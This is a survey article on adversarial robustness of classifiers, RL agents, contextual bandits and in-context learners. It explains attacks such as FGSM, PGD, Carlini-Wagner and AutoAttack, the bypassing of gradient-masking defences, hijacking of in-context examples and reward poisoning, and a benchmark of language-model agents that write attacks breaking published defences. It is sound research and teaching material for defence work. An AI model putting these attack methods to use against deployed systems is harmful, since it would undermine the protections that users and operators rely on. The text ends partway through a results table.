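# Adversarial robustness of learned models in supervised, reinforcement and contextual learning

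## What does it mean for a learned model to be robust to attack?

A learned model gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is adversarially robust if it keeps working when someone deliberately alters its inputs or the data it learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to use gradients to construct attacks on neural networks. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, but the same problem arises for agents that learn from rewards and for models that pick up a task from examples in their prompt.

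### A small change to one image

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual illustration. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

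The change moved each value slightly in the direction that raised the network's loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the input values. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input shifts the score by $w^\top \eta$. If every entry of $\eta$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a photograph stored as 150,000 numbers, with $m = 0.01$, changing each number by only $\epsilon = 0.007$ shifts the score by 10.5.

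Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in that sum, so tolerance to noise is poor evidence of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, while two networks trained on randomly perturbed digits misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

### Perturbation, budget and threat model

A perturbation, usually written $\delta$, is the deliberate change made to an input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ and that the model answers differently. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Benchmarks normally compare the model's answer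 on $x'$ with the true label, not with its answer on $x$. An input that the model already gets wrong therefore counts as a failure whatever the value of $\epsilon$, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

The budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation, so its meaning depends on the norm used to measure size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length. A change of 0.007 to each of 150,000 values has size 0.007 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and about 2.7 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

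Norms are an imperfect stand-in for "a change that should not matter". Anderson and colleagues reproduce an image of a stop sign with stickers on it. The change is plainly visible, yet people read the sign easily and networks misread it. A budget can also be too large to be useful. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, requires the budget to stay below the length of the vector that separates the two classes, since a stronger attacker could erase the signal. For agents, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, warn that an extremely large set of allowed perturbations drives the best policy towards picking actions uniformly at random.

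Budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what it may change, by how much and when. On knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues separate three cases:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, its training data and any defence. Few real attackers are so well informed, but the case tests a model against the worst adversary.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model, though it may be able to send queries and read the answers.
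- A gray-box attacker falls in between, knowing for instance the architecture but not the parameters.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fully specified example with three attackers. The first computes exact gradients of the target classifier. The second has no access to the target's parameters and builds its perturbations on a substitute network trained on the same data. The third only queries the target. All three must keep the perturbation within a fixed norm bound, and they succeed if the classifier predicts the wrong label.

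The main types of attack, classified by timing, are evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, as in the panda example. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, labels or rewards from which the model learns, and the damage appears later on unaltered inputs.

### Four learners, and two senses of "contextual"

A classifier maps an input $x$ to a label $y$. Training on labelled pairs minimises a loss, typically cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The classifier handles each input independently, so fooling it on one input does not affect its prediction on the next.

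At every step, an agent receives an observation of the environment's state, its policy selects an action, and the environment gives a reward and moves to its next state. The return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. An attacker has more possible targets here than with a classifier. Schott and colleagues list observations, actions, states and the dynamics of the environment. A false observation is the closest case to the panda example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model it with an adversary that replaces the observed state $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$ of neighbouring states. The true state doesn't change, and the environment continues from it. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

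Robustness is a more difficult concept for agents than for classifiers because an agent's actions affect what happens next. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward once the adversary mixes up the observations. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it ignores its observations and the adversary cannot affect it. They also prove that sometimes no single policy of the usual kind, which uses only the current observation, is best from every state against the strongest adversary.

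"Contextual learning" has two senses, and both belong to the subject. They share little beyond the word.

The older sense is the contextual bandit. Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, use the example of a news site. In each round the site sees some information about a reader (the context), picks one of $K$ articles (the action) and observes whether the reader clicks (the reward). It never learns what the reader would have done with the other articles. The score is regret, the reward lost against always choosing the best action. In their model the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x_t$ is $\langle\theta_a, x_t\rangle$, with $\theta_a$ unknown to the learner, so regret after $T$ rounds is

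$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \langle \theta_{a_t^*}, x_t \rangle - \langle \theta_{a_t}, x_t \rangle \right),$$

where $a_t^*$ is the best action for that context and $a_t$ the one taken. An attacker can falsify the reward after the choice or the context before it. If it falsifies the context, the site picks an article for a reader who does not exist, while the click still comes from the real one.

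The newer sense is in-context learning. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, receives a few solved examples followed by a new question and works out the task from the examples while its weights stay fixed. In the simplest studies, the prompt is a list $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}})$. Kumano keeps the examples clean and lets the adversary perturb the query, which is evasion applied to in-context learning. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, keep the query unchanged and let the adversary replace examples to force a chosen answer. They call this hijacking and measure the adversary's budget by the number of examples replaced rather than by a distance.

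The two senses are close to each other in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025). The paper's transformer chooses actions in bandit problems using a record of its past actions and rewards, so the bandit's feedback becomes part of its prompt.

### One objective for all of them

Ordinary training chooses parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary between the data and the loss:

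$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss, and the expectation averages over inputs $x$ and labels $y$ from the data. The condition $\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$ can be replaced by any other set of perturbations that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change to each input that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation is the defence, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. Training a model with both searches is called adversarial training. The formula is attractive because it covers every allowed perturbation rather than a list of known attacks.

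The inner problem has an exact solution for logistic regression, which assigns an input $x$ to class $y = 1$ or $y = -1$ by the sign of $w^\top x + b$. The model is correct when the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation shifts each input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin. This reduces the margin by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ for every input, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

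Deep networks allow no such formula. An attack such as PGD, which increases the loss in many small steps, finds a harmful perturbation, but not provably the worst one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Even this bound is often low enough to show that a model is not robust. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, an ordinary six-layer network kept 5% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing would get 10%.

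For an agent, the objective becomes the largest expected return under the worst allowed observations:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu(s) \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Kumano's version for in-context learning is Mądry's formula averaged over many tasks, with one shared set of weights and a different set of examples in each prompt. Bandits fit the pattern more loosely, because the attacker's cost usually adds up over rounds instead of being capped afresh for each input.

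| Setting | What the learner tries to keep low | What the attacker changes | Score, with and without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Loss on the true label | The input | Accuracy |
| Agent | Negative return | The observation (in other threat models, actions or dynamics) | Return per episode |
| Contextual bandit | Regret | The context, or the reward it observes | Cumulative regret, counted in true rewards |
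| In-context learner | Loss on the query, averaged over tasks | The query, or the examples or rewards in the prompt | Error on the query; for decision tasks, true reward or regret |

A model's performance needs to be measured twice, once without attack and once under a named attack, and the second result depends on how hard the tester tried to make the model fail. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent's return without attack and its lowest return across three families of attack. It ran 2,328 attackers against each method in each environment, while earlier work used 30, 50 or 216.

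### Classification as a one-step bandit

The settings are more closely related than they appear in the table. Classification becomes a contextual bandit problem if the input is the context, the labels are the actions, the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, and each episode ends after one step. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) converts three standard labelled datasets in this way to test bandit algorithms.

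If a policy $\pi$ picks label $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, its expected reward on $x$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of being right, so the policy with the highest average reward is also the most accurate. Regret is also the same under either loss. As *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) points out, the bandit loss is the usual count of mistakes shifted by a constant, and the constant cancels when one subtracts the loss of the best rule.

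A classifier in training receives the correct label as feedback, while a bandit learner, in the formulation of *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), is told only whether its guess was correct. With ten labels, a wrong guess leaves nine candidates, so the learner has to explore. For this reason, the Banditron, an early algorithm that the survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes, guesses a label at random in a fixed share of rounds.

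Zou and colleagues instead use the equivalence to train image classifiers by reward, with full access to the labelled data, and then attack the finished network by perturbing images. The threat model is still that of a classifier, even though the network is trained with a bandit's reward signal.

### Learners that train while in use

NIST's division between training-stage and deployment-stage attacks suits a classifier that stops learning before it is deployed. A bandit keeps learning for as long as it runs, updating its estimates after each reward. The common algorithms that Garcelon and colleagues attack estimate each action's value by regression on all past rounds in which they took that action, so a single false reward affects every later estimate for it. Poisoning the learner and attacking the deployed system are therefore the same act. A "training-time defence" for a bandit has to work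 during use rather than before release, by changing the rule for updating or exploring to limit the influence of corrupted rounds. Tests also measure performance during learning. For example, *Learning to Attack* (2026) tracks the regret that bandit algorithms accumulate over 5,000 steps while the attack is under way.

In-context learning blurs the line from the other side. False rewards at deployment do nothing to an ordinary trained agent, because its policy does not read rewards. The transformer of Sasnauskas and colleagues does read them, and an attacker who falsifies them corrupts the learning that takes place inside the prompt although no weight changes. The defence can still come earlier, in the training that fixed those weights. (In their notation $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of steps with a corrupted reward. A separate budget, enforced by a penalty, limits how far the rewards move.)

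In all four settings, the defences considered here change how the model learns. Other defences are added to a model after training. Detectors discard suspicious inputs, safety shields overrule an agent's action, and randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. Schott and colleagues treat these separately from adversarial training, and Zou and colleagues leave input filters, smoothing and ensembles out of their experiments so that any difference in robustness comes from the training.

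## Which attacks are the standard tests for classifiers?

A classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robustness, so it means little unless we know which attack was used. Researchers have settled on a small set of attacks for images.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the attack behind the panda example. It takes the direction for each pixel value from the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises, and it spends the full budget on every value. Anderson and colleagues give the formula, here in the notation used above:

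$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The linear calculation from the panda example also works for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value can shift the score by about 0.00031, and changing all of them can shift it by about 0.96. No pixel changes visibly, but if the score is the log-odds between two classes, a shift of 0.96 is enough to lower the model's confidence in the right answer from 72% to 50%.

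In a deep network, unlike a linear model, the gradient changes as the image moves, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update for the $\ell_\infty$ norm as

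$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x_k), y))\big),$$

where $B$ is the set of images within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in $B$.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into $B$: any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original returns to the limit.
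4. Repeat from step 2, usually for a fixed number of steps.

For instance, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a value already 7/255 above its original can rise by only 1/255 more. For a Euclidean budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

A single run of PGD can end at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a misclassified image exists elsewhere in $B$. Testers therefore run PGD from several random starting points and count the original image as a failure if any run succeeds.

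### Carlini–Wagner

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss up. The Carlini–Wagner attacks, from 2017, look for the smallest perturbation that works. In the form that Tramèr and colleagues give, the attack maximises

$$\ell(x', y) - \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_p .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalizes distance from the original image. If it is too high, the attack stays near the original and fails, so a binary search looks for a value just low enough for the attack to succeed without changing the image more than needed. This gives a distance for each image, from which a tester can calculate accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget.

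Carlini and Wagner also changed the loss. A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Cross-entropy first turns the logits into probabilities. The Carlini–Wagner loss, $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, directly compares the highest logit among the wrong classes with the logit of the correct class $y$, and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

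### The four parts of AutoAttack

Testers using PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. It counts the classifier as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

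APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an adaptive step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising. With the same number of steps, it beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of the 43 networks Croce and Hein tested.

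Targeted APGD uses the same search with a different loss, because cross-entropy fails on very confident networks. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0, and the computer eventually rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every entry, so PGD got nowhere. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack worked much better. The Carlini–Wagner loss escapes the rounding, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Their own loss cancels the scale:

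$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Here $t$ is the wrong class the attack targets, and $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The attack runs once for each of nine wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

FAB, like Carlini–Wagner, seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and one target class as flat and moves the input toward it. This requires gradients of the logits but not of a loss. Square Attack needs no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses the classifier's scores to keep those that bring the image closer to misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries.

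Croce and Hein's results show why one attack is not enough. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, at a budget of about 8/255. The networks come from papers by Mądry et al., Pang et al., Wang and Zhang, and Xiao et al., and the last column gives the robust accuracy those papers reported.

| Network | No attack | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
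|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The three gradient attacks (APGD-CE, targeted APGD and FAB) perform about equally well against Mądry's adversarially trained network, and Square is weaker. APGD-CE barely lowers the accuracy of Pang's network, but targeted APGD and FAB fool it on every image. FAB is the strongest single attack on Wang and Zhang's network but finds no adversarial examples for Xiao's. Xiao's defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept and abruptly alter the output. Gradients therefore carry little information, and Square, which doesn't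 use them, does best.

APGD-CE is worth including for classifiers with a random component, though it looks dispensable from the table alone. On these classifiers, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 draws of the randomness. One such classifier, with a reported robust accuracy of 47.6%, had an accuracy of 11.7% under APGD-CE and 79.3% under Square. FAB works poorly on these classifiers because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness restores the correct classification.

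Across 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases. Targeted APGD was the most dependable component, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one network.

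### When gradients mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when gradients give an attack no useful direction even though images that fool the classifier still exist nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it unavoidable, and describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds its input. Stochastic gradients vary with random choices the defence makes at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a long loop of computation.

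They also list five signs of trouble:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps, although the latter ought to be stronger.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
- Attacks with no limit on size fail to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds harmful images where gradient attacks find none.
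- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The third sign is easy to check by reasoning. At a budget of 0.5, half the range of a pixel value, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to recognise. If the classifier still scores above chance at that budget, the attack has failed to find the grey image.

Testers often add a sixth sign, that more attack steps do not help, but it is weaker evidence than the other five. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levelled off after a few steps even on soundly trained networks, because the step size was fixed. A flat loss curve may therefore mean that the attack is badly tuned and the defence is sound.

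Passing all five checks proves little either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that it misses some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network.

### How published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues developed the list while attacking nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a formal proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially, using a separate technique for each kind of obfuscation.

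For shattered gradients, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. If the defence only cleans up the image, its output resembles its input, so the approximation can just return the input unchanged. For randomised defences, expectation over transformation averages gradients over many random draws. For defences that use loops, the attack searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so it can skip the loop.

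Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 47% at that budget, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack, probably because the designers trained it against their own weak attack. Their results already included a sign of this weakness, since images crafted on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did.

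Another team resized and padded each image at random, and considered an attack over all the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over these choices and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscation, and they could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

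Researchers responded by asking for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. They then broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended baseline.

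These attacks required no new techniques. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Several had also chosen a loss that did not reliably measure the attack's success, so even maximising it perfectly could produce an image that the classifier still got right. Tramèr and colleagues kept close to plain gradient ascent, targeted the one or two components that each defence relied on, and added complexity only when something simpler failed. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

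This seems to conflict with AutoAttack, which appeared within weeks of their paper and is fully automated. The two are compatible if AutoAttack is treated as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein describe it. Failing AutoAttack shows that a defence is broken, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on it, in four tracks. The newest entries in the two CIFAR-10 tracks are from 2024.

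| Dataset | Norm and budget | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 |

Results from different tracks are not comparable. In the linear example above, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can shift the score by at most 0.28, while the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can shift it by up to 0.96. So the Euclidean track is a milder test of that model, regardless of how it was trained.

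The leaderboard excludes some kinds of defence. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a later benchmark with similar restrictions, requires a model to give the same output each time for the same input, have nonzero gradients, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies. These conditions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. *RobustBench* (2020) argues that no standard test works reliably on the excluded defences and that each needs its own slow adaptive attack. The paper acknowledges that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but considers this better than listing defences whose robustness would be badly overestimated.

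The ranking covers defences that gradient attacks can test fairly, which in practice means adversarial training and its variants. Methods that purify an image with a generative model before classifying it are largely missing, but their absence doesn't indicate whether they are robust.

A fixed suite has limits even for admitted models. Because the suite is public, a designer can keep adjusting a defence until it passes. Its scores can also still overstate robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that outdid AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Each track also measures only one norm at one budget, whereas *MultiRobustBench* includes attacks that shift colours and displace pixels. AutoAttack is still a much better filter than PGD alone. For example, the reward-trained classifier of Zou and colleagues withstands PGD but fails under AutoAttack.

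*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade-long cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training has survived, but according to the paper, it scales poorly to larger models and does not transfer across threat models.

### Automating the tester

Two recent projects try to take over parts of the expert's job. Talluri's Auto-ART adds checks around a library of more than 50 attacks. Before any expensive attack runs, it computes two numbers. The first, a robustness index, compares how far apart the classes lie in the network's last internal layer with how widely the images of one class scatter:

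$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

with negative values set to zero. The second is the average size of the loss gradient, and a value above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking. Auto-ART also looks for a gap between white-box and black-box results and for gradients that change under slight noise, and it flags a model when at least two of these three masking signals appear. During testing it gives a flagged model a different mix of attacks. It chooses attacks partly from a memory of what worked before, and it reports the worst result across three norms, spatial changes and changes of meaning.

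The index ranked ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. The full set of signals caught 92% of twelve set-ups with known masking. Accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under $\ell_\infty$ alone, although the size of the gap depends on the budget chosen for each norm.

The masking check deserves less confidence than the ranking. It treats large gradients as suspicious, but gradients vanish in the overconfident networks that Croce and Hein describe, so such a network would pass this part of the test. The gradient check flagged the two least robust of the ten models. Croce and Hein also tested one of these, from a 2020 paper by Wong and colleagues. The gradient-based attack APGD-CE reduced its accuracy to 45.9%, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 53.3%.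 Since gradients helped the attacker, the flag looks like a false alarm caused by the model's low robustness.

The claimed thirtyfold saving in time is also uncertain, because Talluri gives the time for a full AutoAttack run as about 360 seconds per model in one place and 1,080 to 5,420 seconds in another. The thresholds come from the same leaderboard as the test models, and nobody has yet checked them on other datasets.

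*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language-model agent can do the harder part alone, which is to design an attack for a particular defence. The team searched 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code of 46 to run, which yielded 51 implementations. The set contains only one or a few variants of adversarial training because they look alike to an attacker. The team also added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear.

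The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and it must return altered images within a set perturbation limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The team's own agent works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, apply FGSM to check that the gradient is useful for an attack, then extend the attack to many steps.

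The last two rows of this table show newer scores for *AutoAdvExBench*, from the July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 score almost the same on the course exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. Much of the difficulty is in the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and broke 11. In the first round of tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. When a gradient existed but was misleading, the agent never found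 the fix that Athalye and colleagues would have applied.

These scores measure the agents better than the defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that their versions of some defences may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one on the benchmark does not settle whether the original is broken. Some defences can also be broken by searches without gradients, which let the agent skip the hard stages. Still, the combined agents broke 37% of the real defences with no expert adapting the attack by hand, which weakens the 2020 claim that such work cannot be automated. Those agents are more than a year older than current models, so 37% is better read as a lower bound on what agents can now break.

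## How are classifiers trained to resist attack?

Adversarial training, the defence that has best withstood these tests, trains the classifier on images produced by an attack such as PGD. Later methods change the loss, reduce the computation the attack needs, or replace the attack with a calculation that covers every allowed perturbation.

### PGD adversarial training

Ordinary training takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Mądry and colleagues put a second loop inside this one. For each batch, the training program does the following:

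1. It adds random noise within the budget to every image.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs $N$ steps of PGD on each image.
3. It holds the perturbed images fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss on them.

The next batch starts from fresh noise, and PGD attacks the updated weights.

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training does this once per update. PGD training does it $N + 1$ times, once for each of the $N$ attack steps and once for the weights. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each update took eight gradient computations. On MNIST they used 40 steps, so each update took 41.

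Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, which suggests that one run per image is enough for training.

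The method also needs a larger network. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images from one another, while a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues applied PGD training to very small networks on MNIST, the networks gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training made them accurate.

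### TRADES

PGD training trains the network only on perturbed images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method that uses clean and perturbed images together. TRADES starts by splitting the robust error, which is the classifier's error rate under attack, into two parts. The first is the error rate on clean images. The second is the fraction of images that the classifier gets right when clean but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

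Reducing a classifier's error on clean inputs can raise its robust error, meaning its error under attack, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that learns the stripes makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can always move the input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

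The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error. In the form that *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives, it is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\Vert\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The inner attack therefore searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack adds a tiny amount of random noise before taking PGD steps.

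The weight $\beta$ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
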